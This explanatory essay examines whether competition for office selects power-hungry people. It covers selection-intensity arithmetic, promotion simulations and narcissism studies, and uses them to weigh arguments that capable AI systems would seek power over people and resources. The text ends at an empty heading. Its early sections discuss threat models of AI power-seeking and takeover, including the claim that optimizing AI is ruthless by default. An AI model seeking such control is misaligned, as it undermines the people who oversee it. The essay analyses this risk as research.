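# Selection of Power-Seeking Personalities into Leadership, and What It Suggests about AI

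## The argument and the personality traits it relies on

Political writers have long suspected that competition for high office favours people with an unusually strong desire for power. Psychologists study this using questionnaires, group experiments and career records. They distinguish leadership emergence, which is coming to be seen or chosen as a group's leader, from leadership effectiveness, which is performing well in that role.

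The question now also matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to seek power, meaning they would try to gain and keep control over people or resources, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Sceptics reply that humans are also capable, yet most settle for a moderate share of power. That comparison looks weaker if the people who end up in charge are those who want more.

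### Why most capable people stop at enough

The expectation that AI systems will seek power usually rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will all pursue money, influence and survival because these help with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that such things are useful but disputes the inference that agents will therefore pursue them, because agents have many goals at once. Thorstad has plenty of use for money but would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Nearly everyone wants some money and influence, but far fewer people would take a great deal of either at serious cost to others, and "precious few" want control over humanity. Thorstad adds that most people would find world domination unappealing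 even if they thought they could achieve it.

A related argument concerns utility maximizers, which in the strict sense always take whichever option scores highest on one fixed measure. No physical system can do that much computation, so Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses "pseudo-agent" for anything, including a human, that pushes towards goals without such consistency. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat that also controls the windows. Far beyond these is a system that would fund research, influence the surrounding culture and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Humans may not be very far along this spectrum, but Grace still finds them close enough to maximizers "to be alarming". This is a difficulty for anyone who finds human moderation reassuring.

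Institutions fit the same pattern. Grace rewrites the standard case for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and finds that most of it still sounds plausible. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual could, but other people have so far been able to manage the harm they cause.

Grace and Thorstad give different reasons for human restraint, though. Grace attributes it largely to difficulty. Someone looking for romance could in principle use control of the universe, but getting it would take such an absurd amount of effort that the idea never comes up. Thorstad attributes restraint to what people value. If people hold back only because conquest is hard, their restraint is poor evidence about anyone for whom it has become easy, and a head of government is closer to that position than someone looking for romance is.

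Survey evidence supports the claim that most people's wants have a limit, at least for money. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. According to Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, fewer than a quarter chose the top option of $100 billion, which would have made them the richest person in the world at the time. Economists objected, citing older work by Richard Easterlin that found wants rise in step with incomes. Bain and Bongiorno reanalyzed Easterlin's data, which came from a US survey about ten goods such as a second car or a vacation home. Using all the respondents, they found that richer people had fewer unmet wants and that many people had none. Reviewers replied that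 ten goods cannot cover everything a person might want, which is a fair objection but applies equally to Easterlin's finding.

Byrnes (2026) presents the bluntest version of the objection, and rejects it, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). An imagined optimist observes that roughly 100% of the minds anyone has met, human or language model, are not ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes replies that algorithms that search for whatever action best achieves an objective are ruthless by default, and that humans are an exception because evolution gave them social instincts. This argument is about how algorithms work, so it doesn't depend on what presidents and chief executives are like. People who appeal to leadership instead accept humans as the evidence and argue that the optimist has sampled the wrong ones.

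### The reply, and where it can break

The argument is old. In the Nobel lecture *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, Russell (1950) called love of power insatiable and thought that, because it is mainly a vice of energetic people, its effects are "out of all proportion to its frequency". Davidson (2025), in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, applies the same reasoning to a person who uses AI to seize the world. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and whoever did this would probably be among the least moral. However, seizing the world would select for such people much more strongly than winning a promotion does, and nearly all the evidence on human leaders concerns promotions, appointments and elections.

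Spelled out, the reply has four steps:

1. People differ in their appetite for power.
2. Competition for posts favours those with more of it.
3. Those who reach the top act as maximizers.
4. AI systems vary too, and developers, users and markets select among them in a similar way.

Bain and Bongiorno's survey, which supports the objection, also gives some support to the claim that appetites differ. Between 8% and 39% of respondents, depending on the country, wanted as much money as they could get, and these people tended to value power and success more than the others did. If a contest drew its winners from this minority, they would be quite unlike the general population. But respondents gave up nothing by choosing the highest option, so their answers don't show what they would sacrifice to get the money.

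That gap is the weak point of the reply. Appetites for power could differ widely, and the people with the strongest appetites could win every contest, without any maximizer reaching the top. Suppose, as a toy model, that power *p* is worth *a* × ln *p* to someone, where *a* is the strength of the appetite, and that each further unit of power brings a burden *c* in lost time, lost friendships and added risk. One more unit then brings a gain of about *a*/*p*, which shrinks as *p* grows. The person stops where the gain equals the burden, at *p* = *a*/*c*. A person with twice the appetite would still stop, at twice as much power.

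An economist would also call this person a utility maximizer with modest tastes, and Grace notes that some utility functions are easy to satisfy. In the AI debate, "maximizer" has to mean something narrower, an agent that is never satisfied and keeps pushing for more of one thing, giving up other values to get it.

If each rise in rank makes further power easier to gain, *c* falls and the person stops seeking power at a higher level than they otherwise would. They could therefore look more and more like a maximizer as they rise, even though their personality and what they want haven't changed.

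### A test for a maximizer

The narrower definition yields three conditions that one can check against a real leader's conduct.

- No point of satisfaction: the person goes on seeking power after having enough for every purpose they had before.
- One goal over all others: when power conflicts with money, family, party or policy, power wins, and does so regularly.
- Little restraint by norms: the person breaks rules and promises when that pays, and holds back mainly for fear of getting caught.

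The argument applies only to a leader who has all of these traits. A person can have one and lack another. A stamp collector may never have enough stamps but still pay for each one. A hunger striker may put a cause above their own life but eat again once the government gives in. A swindler may ignore every norm but stop once he has enough money to retire.

Russell's own examples show how demanding this test is. Napoleon seems to meet the condition about satisfaction. When the Prussian general Blücher saw Napoleon's palaces in 1814, he thought him a fool to have had all that and gone running after Moscow. But Russell does not count Napoleon as a pure case of love of power, because vanity drove him too. The purest type in the lecture is Baron Holstein, who by Russell's account controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906 while living in a slum, refusing court invitations and blackmailing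 the Chancellor. Holstein gave up comfort and fame, and his blackmail showed little restraint. But he used his hold on the Chancellor to get the foreign policy he preferred, and Russell does not suggest that he also wanted the army or the treasury. Although Russell called love of power insatiable, he thought that most ordinary politicians prefer one party to the other and subordinate their love of power to that preference, so by his account most of them fail the test.

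The condition about norms needs some account of why people follow them. Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, proposes that the human brain has a built-in "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when someone they are attending to seems pleased with them. In this account, the feeling extends to imagined onlookers, so people take pride in following norms even when alone. Sociopaths are a partial exception. The brain mechanism is a hypothesis, but the behaviour it would explain is familiar. Byrnes also traces status-seeking to the same reward. If that is right, the craving for approval that makes a leader ambitious also restrains them, so a strong drive for status is no sign that they have stopped caring about norms.

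### The traits and how psychologists measure them

Hardly any study measures maximizing. Researchers use personality questionnaires instead, and most of the evidence on leaders concerns the five traits below. The first three make up the Dark Triad. Their sample statements come from the Short Dark Triad questionnaire, as quoted in *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language*. The other two belong to the "Big Five", the standard broad dimensions of personality, and their statements come from the Big Five Inventory.

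| Trait | What a high scorer is like | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | Grandiose, entitled, in need of admiration | "People see me as a natural leader" |
| Machiavellianism | Cynical, calculating, ready to manipulate others | "Most people can be manipulated" |
| Psychopathy | Bold, callous, poor at self-restraint | "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" |
| Extraversion | Sociable and assertive | "Has an assertive personality" |
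| Agreeableness | Kind and cooperative | "Is considerate and kind to almost everyone" |

Disagreeableness is the low end of agreeableness. Narcissism and psychopathy here are traits that anyone can have to some degree, and a high score is not a diagnosis. For example, *Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry* (Back, Kuefner and colleagues, 2013) studies grandiose narcissism in the general population, not the personality disorder. Researchers also distinguish two ways of gaining rank, which are behaviors more than traits. Dominance means intimidating others, and prestige means earning their respect through skill and generosity.

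None of these traits amounts to maximizing power, and some work against it. For example, a single-minded power-seeker would often forgo quick and nasty payback.

Scores on such questionnaires have no natural unit, so psychologists express them in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, and only about one in 44 scores more than two above it. This measures where someone stands relative to other people, not how extreme they are in absolute terms. The Short Dark Triad has nine statements per trait, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals run from 9 to 45. *Neural fingerprint of the dark triad* reports an average psychopathy score of 18.66 in its sample. Someone who ticked the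 middle option for all nine statements would score 27, well above that average, without agreeing with any callous statement.

The three dark traits overlap only in part, so evidence that leaders are narcissistic is weak evidence that they are Machiavellian or psychopathic. *Is the Dark Triad Better Studied Using a Variable- or a Person-Centered Approach?* found a correlation of .50 between Machiavellianism and psychopathy, .23 between narcissism and psychopathy, and .20 between narcissism and Machiavellianism. A correlation measures how closely two things go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. When both traits are measured in standard deviations from the mean, multiplying a group's average on one trait by the correlation gives its expected average on the other. If a group of leaders averaged two standard deviations above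 the mean in narcissism, we would expect them to average only about 0.4 above it in Machiavellianism and just under 0.5 in psychopathy.

A further problem is that some of the correlation between narcissism and leadership comes from the wording of the questions. In the *NPI-13*, a short narcissism questionnaire by Gentile, Miller, Hoffman and colleagues, respondents choose between paired statements, such as "I have a strong will to power" and "Power for its own sake doesn't interest me". This pair measures power-seeking about as directly as a questionnaire can, and it counts towards a Leadership/Authority subscale that also includes "I am a born leader". A person who already leads has good reason to agree with such statements.

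The statement closest to the maximizer test, "I will never be satisfied until I get all that I deserve", belongs to a different subscale, Entitlement/Exploitativeness. Someone can get the maximum score for wanting authority and zero for being insatiable, or the reverse, and readers of a study that reports only the total score cannot tell which. Even someone who agrees with the statement could be satisfied by getting what they think they deserve.

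### Sought, chosen or changed

Suppose a survey finds that current leaders want power far more than the average person does. They may have sought the post while people who wanted power less stayed away, which is self-selection. Someone else may have chosen them because the promotion filter (the rules and judgements that decide who moves up) happened to reward the trait or something that goes with it, such as confidence. Or they may have had an ordinary desire for power when they arrived, and holding the post increased it.

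Older writers often held more than one of these views at once. Hayek (1944), in *Why the Worst Get on Top*, argued that totalitarian systems themselves lift thugs to power, and rejected the comforting belief that such regimes were vile only because thugs happened to found them. This is an argument about selection, but its epigraph is Lord Acton's line that power corrupts, which is a claim about change. Russell believed in both, arguing that love of power drives people upwards and that the experience of power then increases it, in petty officials and employers of servants as much as in autocrats. Davidson raises the possibility that power could also make people behave better, since people often behave badly to get ahead and someone securely on top has less need to.

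A survey of sitting leaders cannot separate these explanations. To isolate self-selection, researchers have to compare people who run for a post with similar people who do not. To isolate the filter, they have to compare winning candidates with losing ones. To detect change, they have to measure the same people before and after they gain power, ideally alongside others who narrowly missed out. Even then, leaders may behave differently because the post gives them new opportunities, while their desire for power stays the same.

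The four-step reply works only if leaders are power-hungry mainly because power-hungry people seek leadership or are chosen for it. If holding the post itself makes people power-hungry, their initial differences in appetite for power hardly matter, and a contest that screened out every ambitious candidate would still produce a dangerous leader within a few years.

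## How far promotion contests can shift a trait

Power-hungry people could have an edge in every promotion contest, and an organization's leaders might still not be much more power-hungry than everyone else. How much the winners differ from the other contestants depends on how strongly the trait is correlated with winning and on how few people win. Animal breeders worked out the arithmetic long ago to predict how much a herd would improve if they bred only from the best animals. The same arithmetic applies to promotions with little change.

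### A single contest

Suppose everyone who competes for a post gets a score, and the highest scorers win. The score sums up everything the contest rewards, including competence, confidence, connections and luck on the day. Suppose also that the score and the trait of interest, such as appetite for power, both follow a bell curve. We measure both in standard deviations from the average and call the correlation between them *r*.

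Multiplying the winners' average score by *r* then gives their expected average on the trait, just as it did for narcissism and Machiavellianism:

winners' average on the trait = *r* × *i*

Here *i* is the winners' average score, which breeders call the selection intensity. *Selected proportion and selection intensity*, from the Dutch agricultural site Groen Kennisnet, explains that the share of animals a breeder keeps is enough to determine *i* if the scores follow a bell curve. If the winners are the share *p* of the population scoring above a cut-off *t*, their average score is the sum of all scores above *t*, each weighted by how common it is, divided by *p*. For a bell curve, the weighted sum equals φ(*t*), the height of the curve at the cut-off, so *i* = φ(*t*)/*p*. *Properties of Distributions*, a set of notes on quantitative genetics, gives the same formula for a trait in any units.

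If only the top 1 in 1,000 win a contest, the cut-off is 3.09 standard deviations above the average. The curve's height there is 0.00337, and dividing that by 0.001 gives an intensity of 3.37. Research on who emerges as leader in groups, which the next section covers, gives an *r* of 0.16. With that value, the winners' average on the trait is 0.16 × 3.37, or about 0.54, standard deviations above everyone else's.

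The table repeats the calculation for contests of different severity, all with *r* = 0.16. The figure in the last column would be about 2.3% for the whole population.

| Who wins | Selection intensity | Winners' average on the trait | Winners more than two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.13 | 3.0% |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 0.20 | 3.5% |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.28 | 4.1% |
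| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.43 | 5.6% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 0.54 | 7.0% |
| Top 1 in 65,536 | 4.39 | 0.70 | 9.4% |

In the row for 1 in 1,000, very power-hungry people are three times as common among the winners as in the population, which is a large effect if a single such person can do great damage. But 93% of the winners are not in that group, and about 29% of all winners want power less than the average person does. A correlation of 0.16 means the trait explains only 2.6% of the variation in scores, so most people who win do so for other reasons.

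The table also shows that making a contest more exclusive raises the winners' average only slightly. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 65,536 makes winning about 65 times harder but adds only 0.16 standard deviations to that average. For the average winner to be two standard deviations above the population average, the intensity would have to be 12.5, which would take a contest with around 10^35 entrants. With a correlation this weak, no single contest among humans could produce winners who are typically that extreme.

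### Eight rounds instead of one

People rarely reach the top in one step, though. They win a first promotion, then compete for the next post against others who have also won one. If an organization holds eight rounds and keeps the top quarter each time, it picks 1 person in 65,536 (4⁸). Those are the same odds as in the single contest, but the result can be very different.

Keeping the top quarter gives a selection intensity of 1.27, so the first round raises the average by 0.16 × 1.27, or about 0.20 standard deviations. Eight such steps would add up to 1.63. The true total is a little lower, about 1.5, because the survivors of each round vary less in their appetite for power than the original entrants did. This makes later shifts smaller, and the eighth round adds only about 0.18. After eight rounds, about 30% of the survivors are more than two standard deviations above the original average,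 compared with 9% of the winners of a single contest.

The difference comes from luck. The winner of the single contest has a score of about 4.39, and their appetite for power, at 0.70, contributes only 0.16 × 0.70 of that, or 0.11. Nearly all the rest comes from exceptional luck, talent or whatever else the contest rewards. In the eight-round version, people keep the same appetite for power but their luck is redrawn each round, so a fluke in the first round gives no advantage in the second. Each round measures the same trait again, and the luck averages out.

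A single contest would need a correlation of about 0.35 to match the effect of the eight rounds, more than double the original 0.16. To bring the average winner to two standard deviations above the mean, a single contest would need a correlation of about 0.46 (2 divided by 4.39), and the trait would then explain a fifth of the variation in scores. Eight rounds would need a correlation of about 0.22 to do the same.

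The shift of 1.5 depends on luck being new in each round. If every round ranked people by the same unchanging score, the same person would come top every time, and eight rounds would give the same result as one, 0.70. Real careers fall in between, because a good year or a friendly boss may not last, but intelligence, schooling and family connections do. If half of the variation in scores that the trait doesn't explain stays with a person from round to round and the other half is new each time, eight rounds move the average by about 0.9. Most of the extra shift from repetition then disappears, so 1.5 is better read as an estimate for favourable conditions than as a forecast for any real company.

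The calculation also assumes that the trait is equally useful at every level. If appetite for power helps more near the top, where there is more power to win, the shift will be larger. Another assumption is that everyone in the population enters the first round. If less ambitious people stay out, the entrants already start above the population average, and the contest's effect adds to that head start. The calculation further assumes that scores and traits follow a bell curve even as far out as one person in 65,536, where nobody can check. (For a field of exactly 65,536 people with one winner, the expected winning score is about 4.3, not 4.39, but the shift still rounds to 0.7.) Finally, it holds each person's character fixed, so any effect of power on the people who have it would be in addition to the shift calculated here.

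Promotion also has a limit that breeding does not. Walsh (2016), in lecture notes on genetics, calls it critical to distinguish the change that selection makes within a generation from the change that carries over to the next. Breeders can select again among the offspring, whose genes combine in new ways, and over many generations they can produce animals more extreme than any in the original herd. Promotion only selects among people already in the company, so no matter how many rounds there are, nobody at the top can have been more power-seeking on joining than the most power-seeking recruit.

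### Small biases in simulated companies

In real organizations, vacancies open when someone leaves, levels differ in size, and some people wait years for a chance at promotion, whereas the example above used eight uniform rounds. The best-known attempt to simulate how a small advantage builds up under these more realistic conditions concerns sex discrimination. It is useful here because being male slightly raises a person's score in the simulations, as being power-hungry does in the example above.

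Martell, Lane and Emrich (1996) simulated an institution with eight levels, with many people at the bottom and few at the top. According to Valian's *Beyond Gender Schemas* (2005), they started with equal numbers of men and women at every level and gave men an advantage that accounted for 1% of the variability in promotion. After many rounds of promotion, the top level was 65% male.

A characteristic that explains 1% of the variation has a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome, so the simulated bias was weaker than the 0.16 in the examples above. A single contest with that bias would have to select about the top 1 in 375 to produce a group of winners that was 65% male. Seven rounds of promotion that each kept the top quarter, with luck drawn anew each time, would produce a group that was about 86% male. The simulated hierarchy therefore compounded the bias much less than these idealized rounds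 would have.

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the simulation and found that the male advantage takes decades to build up when promotion cycles are of typical length. It also requires a constant gap between men's and women's average ratings, and random departures at a low, steady rate. The effect weakens if more people leave or if departures are more closely linked to performance, for instance if poor performers are the ones who go. A power-hungry minority would face the same obstacles. A small edge would have less time to accumulate in a young firm with high turnover than in an old bureaucracy where people stay for their whole careers.

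The shape of an organization also affects how strongly promotion filters for a trait. Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007), in *Simulating Gender Stratification*, modeled three companies. The largest, based on a real Fortune 500 firm, had 27,531 managers on seven levels, from 20,160 at the bottom to one chief executive, while the smallest had 757 managers on five levels. Women did somewhat better near the top of the smaller companies, which the researchers attributed to fewer competitions between the bottom and the top and smaller pools of candidates. They also found that filtering nearly stopped when vice-presidents were replaced all at once. This happened because all the vice-presidents left the year after a new chief executive arrived. Replacing them used up much of the pool, so the new vice-presidents looked much like the level below. In a real organization, a purge or a rapid expansion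 could similarly let many ordinary people rise at once.

Robison-Cox and colleagues raised the bias to 5% in some runs and still got more women in the upper levels than the 17% they were trying to explain. They got closer by adding other barriers, such as a division between line jobs, which run the core business, and staff jobs, which support it. This division alone cut the share of women among chief executives to between 25% and 30%. Combined with the 5% bias, it cut the share to 5% in the large company. An evaluator's slight preference can matter much more when some people are also on a track that doesn't lead to the top. If power-hungry people choose the tracks that do, they gain a similar advantage even if no evaluator favours the trait.

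*Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) used a later model to compare which kinds of advantage build up most. Simulated employees worked on projects that each had a 50% chance of success. Each success raised an employee's perceived promotability, and each failure lowered it. At intervals, a random 15% of every level left, and the employees with the highest promotability moved up to replace them. Without any bias, every level stayed half male and half female. The researchers then added six forms of discrimination documented in earlier studies, such as giving women less credit for a success and fewer of the "stretch" projects that count three times as much. When the bias was set so that gender explained about 2% of the variation in credit, a correlation of roughly 0.15, men came to dominate the upper levels.

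Small biases that applied often had the largest effect. Losing out on a stretch project hurt a woman's career far more than getting slightly too little credit for an ordinary success, but it happened too rarely to change the make-up of every level. For a trait like appetite for power, this suggests that everyday behaviour matters most, such as claiming credit in meetings or volunteering to take charge. A person who gains a little from each of a hundred such occasions could end up further ahead than one who makes a single bold move.

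### Why the winner is rarely the most extreme

We can infer little about who comes first from a rise in the average. Given the correlation, the most power-hungry person in a large organization is very unlikely to end up running it, or even to come close.

In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis (2014) observes that when two traits are correlated, the people who are most extreme on one are seldom the most extreme on the other. Height helps in basketball, and the average player in the top American league is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in it. The players with the fastest serves recorded in tennis were not the best players of their time. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, an essay that develops the point, shows the same pattern even in data on grip strength and arm strength. The person with the strongest arm has a very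 strong grip, but a couple of others have clearly stronger grips.

Lewis shows that this pattern appears even when having more of a trait never does harm, though he accepts that it sometimes does, for example when a very tall player is clumsy. In his toy model, wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which count equally and are unrelated. Someone four standard deviations above average in intelligence has an enormous advantage, but there are so few such people that none of them is likely to be exceptionally conscientious too. For every ten people beyond four standard deviations, a bell curve has more than 400 beyond three. Some of those 400 will be well above average in conscientiousness, and the best of them will end up richer than the ten. So the richest person will probably be very intelligent, but not the most intelligent.

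Lewis's model gives intelligence a correlation of about 0.7 with wealth. With a correlation of 0.16 the tails come apart much further. Picture the 65,536 entrants again. The hungriest of them will be about 4.3 standard deviations above average in appetite for power, but their expected score in a single contest is only 0.16 times that, about 0.7, and around 16,000 others would typically beat it. The arithmetic also works the other way round. A typical winner of the single contest is about 0.7 above average in appetite for power, so around 16,000 of the people they defeated wanted power more than they did. After eight rounds with fresh luck, the number is still about 4,000. (Anyone who checks this against the essay should know that it gives the multiplier as "R-square". The correct multiplier is *r* itself, and a correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the variance, where the essay says half.)

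When a trait correlates only weakly with winning, a promotion contest passes over nearly everyone at the far end of that trait. This weakens the argument that competition will find the most power-hungry people in a population of eight billion. Across many countries and companies, though, the share of leaders who are very power-hungry will still be several times the share in the population, and occasionally one of them will be extreme.

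Selection also distorts what researchers see when they study only the winners. A reader's comment below Lewis's essay describes this effect, known as Berkson's paradox. Pupils who do well on the maths part of the SAT, an American college admission test, tend to do well on the verbal part too. But within a single school, pupils with higher maths scores can have lower verbal scores, because schools tend to select pupils with about the same total, so those weaker in one part must be stronger in the other. Similarly, in the simulation by Du and colleagues, the women who reached the upper levels had a better record of successful projects than the men at those levels, because they had needed more successes to get the same credit.

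The same should hold for appetite for power, if it helps people rise. Leaders who lack it will have needed more of something else, such as skill or popularity. Power-hungry leaders would then be less able than their peers on average, even if ability and appetite for power are unrelated in the wider population. Comparing leaders with one another therefore could not, by itself, show that wanting power makes people worse at their jobs.

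### Tournaments that reward taking risks

Everything so far assumes that the trait raises a person's average score. A trait can also help by making results more variable, because a contest with few winners rewards very good results without penalizing frequent bad ones. Someone whose results have the same average as other people's but a standard deviation 20% larger is five times as likely to reach a level that only 1 in 1,000 of the others reach. Meldgin and colleagues also found, in simulations of promotion, that a difference between men and women in the spread of their ratings often had a larger effect than a difference in their average ratings.

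In economics, a tournament is a contest in which the best relative result wins a promotion. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, modelled one in which managers compete to succeed a retiring chief executive. Li summarizes the model in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*. Some managers are overconfident, some rational and some diffident. An overconfident manager often underestimates a project's risk and so takes on more risk than intended. When the gamble pays off, that manager has the highest profit, so the board promotes them.

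A simple example shows how strongly a promotion contest can favor risk-taking. Ten managers compete for one post, which goes to the one with the best results. Nine run projects whose results have a standard deviation of 1, while the tenth, a gambler, picks projects that are just as good on average but have a standard deviation of 2. If all ten took the same risk, each would win 10% of the time, but the gambler wins about 24% of the time. Even if the gambler's results are 0.5 lower on average, so that the company makes less money than it would from a colleague's projects, the gambler still wins about 17% of the time. The gambler is also the most likely to finish last, but that is no worse than finishing second, since only the winner is promoted.

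In Goel and Thakor's model, the board acts to maximize the firm's value, and it deliberately promotes overconfident managers more often than rational ones, even though overconfident managers sometimes make investments that destroy value. Some overconfidence is good for shareholders because a chief executive who dislikes risk will otherwise turn down gambles that the firm would profit from. Too much does harm, and the board fires chief executives who turn out to be excessively overconfident, along with those who are excessively diffident. Selection therefore favors overconfidence only up to a point, whereas in the simple formula more of a useful trait is always better for the person who has it.

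Overconfidence is a different trait from appetite for power, and an overconfident manager might be content with a modest post. But the arithmetic of the ten managers applies to anyone who gambles, including those who know how risky their projects are. A manager who cares about little except the top job has more reason to gamble, since a safe second place is worth almost nothing to them. A more moderate colleague also minds losing a good salary or the team's respect, and so takes fewer risks. A tournament could therefore favour single-minded managers even if the judges dislike ambition and look only at results.

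It is harder to say whether real boards behave like the one in the model. Li finds that a disproportionate number of overconfident chief executives work and retire in innovative industries, as one would expect if boards promote such people where bold bets are most useful. But the same pattern would appear if confident people prefer to work in innovative industries and so sort themselves before any tournament begins.

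## Experiments on who emerges as leader in small groups

When ambitious people choose their own jobs, they can pick the contests that suit them before anyone judges them. Experimenters can prevent this by deciding who takes part. In what psychologists call a leaderless group discussion, they give everyone a personality questionnaire, put strangers into small groups with a shared task and no appointed leader, and afterwards ask who led. Most of the evidence for the correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and leadership comes from exercises like this.

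The design separates some of the explanations that a survey of sitting leaders can't tell apart. Participants fill in the questionnaire before they meet, so leading the group cannot have changed their scores. Everyone in a group is there whether or not they want to lead, so self-selection plays little part. That leaves the promotion filter as the main explanation for any link between the scores and who becomes leader.

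### Students, castaways and managers

In *Leader Emergence*, Brunell, Gentry and colleagues (2008) ran the exercise three times, always in groups of four. In the first study, 432 psychology students played committee members choosing the director of a student union from candidates whom a pilot group had judged equally qualified. Each member of a group argued for a different candidate, and the group had to agree on one. Afterwards the students rated everyone in their group, including themselves, on statements such as "assumed a leadership role in the group".

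Narcissism correlated 0.16 with the leadership ratings a student got from the other three group members. It correlated more strongly with how students rated their own leadership (0.25) and with how much they had wanted to lead (0.30). Narcissists were no better than other students at getting their candidate chosen.

In the second study, 408 students imagined being shipwrecked on a desert island. They ranked 15 salvaged items by their value for survival, first alone and then as a group, and the researchers compared the rankings with those of a military survival instructor. Narcissism correlated only 0.08 with the other members' leadership ratings, which was not statistically significant until the researchers controlled for sex and self-esteem. Narcissists ranked the items no better or worse than anyone else. Students who ranked them well got slightly higher leadership ratings, with a correlation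 of about 0.11.

Wanting to lead also correlated much less with the others' ratings in the shipwreck exercise (0.08) than in the committee exercise (0.44). The correlation for extraversion fell from 0.25 in the committee exercise to 0.02 in the shipwreck exercise. Perhaps eager and talkative people look more like leaders when the task is to persuade than when the problem has a right answer. Two experiments are weak evidence for that, and the students reported their desire to lead only after the discussion, when some may have decided that they had wanted the role they ended up with.

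The result most relevant to the four-step reply concerns the "power" component of the narcissism questionnaire. Brunell and colleagues removed three items about leadership, which eliminated some of the overlap in wording between narcissism and leading. They then separated the power component, with items such as "I have a strong will to power", from an "exhibitionism" component about enjoying attention. When they held the Big Five traits, sex and self-esteem constant, overall narcissism no longer predicted the other members' ratings in either student study, and neither did exhibitionism, but the power component still did. This is about as close as the group experiments come to showing that people follow those who want power. The effect is small, though. A student one standard deviation higher on the power component got ratings only about a ninth to an eighth of a standard deviation higher,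 and both results were barely statistically significant.

The third study used 153 managers on an executive MBA course, with an average age of 44 and about 11 years of managerial experience. They acted as a school board deciding how to spend a large donation. Two observers with about 20 hours of training, rather than the participants, rated each manager on a scale from making no attempt to lead to controlling the whole decision. The observers agreed closely, and narcissism correlated 0.20 with their ratings, so training them did not remove the narcissists' advantage. Companies use very similar exercises in assessment centres to test candidates for management jobs, and these sometimes help decide who gets promoted.

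### Eighteen samples combined

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis. It pools the results of many studies on narcissism to get a more precise estimate than any one of them can give, and it analyzes leadership emergence separately from leadership effectiveness. The emergence analysis covers 18 samples with 3,131 people in total.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Corrected correlation with narcissism |
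|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence, all samples | 18 | 3,131 | 0.16 |
| Emergence, raters knew the person for under a week | 13 | 2,283 | 0.18 |
| Emergence, raters knew the person for a week or more | 5 | 848 | 0.09 |
| Effectiveness, leaving out self-ratings | 32 | 5,593 | 0.03 |
| Effectiveness, rated by supervisors | 19 | 3,390 | 0.04 |
| Effectiveness, rated by subordinates | 10 | 1,697 | 0.12 |
| Effectiveness, rated by peers | 8 | 1,523 | 0.02 |
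| Effectiveness, rated by the leaders themselves | 11 | 1,941 | 0.29 |

With a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and leadership ratings, the most narcissistic member of a group of four would be rated the top leader about 31% of the time, compared with 25% if narcissism made no difference.

"Corrected" means adjusted for random error in the questionnaires and ratings, which weakens the observed correlation. The researchers divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no random error. The average observed correlation was 0.12. With typical reliabilities of 0.87 for the narcissism questionnaire and 0.61 for peer ratings, the corrected correlation is 0.12/√(0.87 × 0.61), or about 0.16.

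This adjustment is right for estimating how narcissism relates to a person's true standing as a leader. It is arguably too large for predicting who gets a post, because real groups and bosses choose based on their own imprecise impressions. Correcting only for error in the narcissism questionnaire gives about 0.13, which would reduce every shift calculated from 0.16 by about a fifth.

### How much of the link is extraversion

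Narcissists tend to be outgoing, and outgoing people tend to emerge as leaders. Grijalva and colleagues therefore asked whether narcissism helps predict who emerges as leader after accounting for extraversion. Across 42 samples totaling 28,345 people, they found a corrected correlation of 0.55 between narcissism and extraversion. An earlier meta-analysis had found a correlation of 0.33 between extraversion and leader emergence.

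If narcissists emerged as leaders only because they are extraverted, narcissism and emergence should correlate at 0.55 × 0.33, or about 0.18. The actual figure, 0.16, is slightly lower, so extraversion leaves nothing for narcissism to explain. A regression that uses both traits to predict emergence gives the same answer. The weight on narcissism, with extraversion held constant, is

(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03

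which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The same calculation gives extraversion a weight of about 0.35. Of two equally extraverted people, the more narcissistic one is no more likely to emerge as leader.

A group that picks extraverts still ends up with leaders who are somewhat more narcissistic than average, even if it doesn't want narcissists. But people apparently respond to energy and assertiveness, and if so, callousness and entitlement don't themselves help anyone become a leader.

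Extraversion includes assertiveness, however, so holding extraversion constant may remove some of the drive to take charge that the argument about power concerns. Grijalva and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether narcissists emerge as leaders because they are dominant or because they talk a lot. They also could not test the components of narcissism separately, because few studies reported them. Their result therefore does not contradict the small effect of the power component in Brunell's student groups. Among Brunell's managers, narcissism kept nearly all its predictive value when the researchers held sociability constant, but sociability covers only the outgoing, talkative side of extraversion.

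### Strangers and classmates

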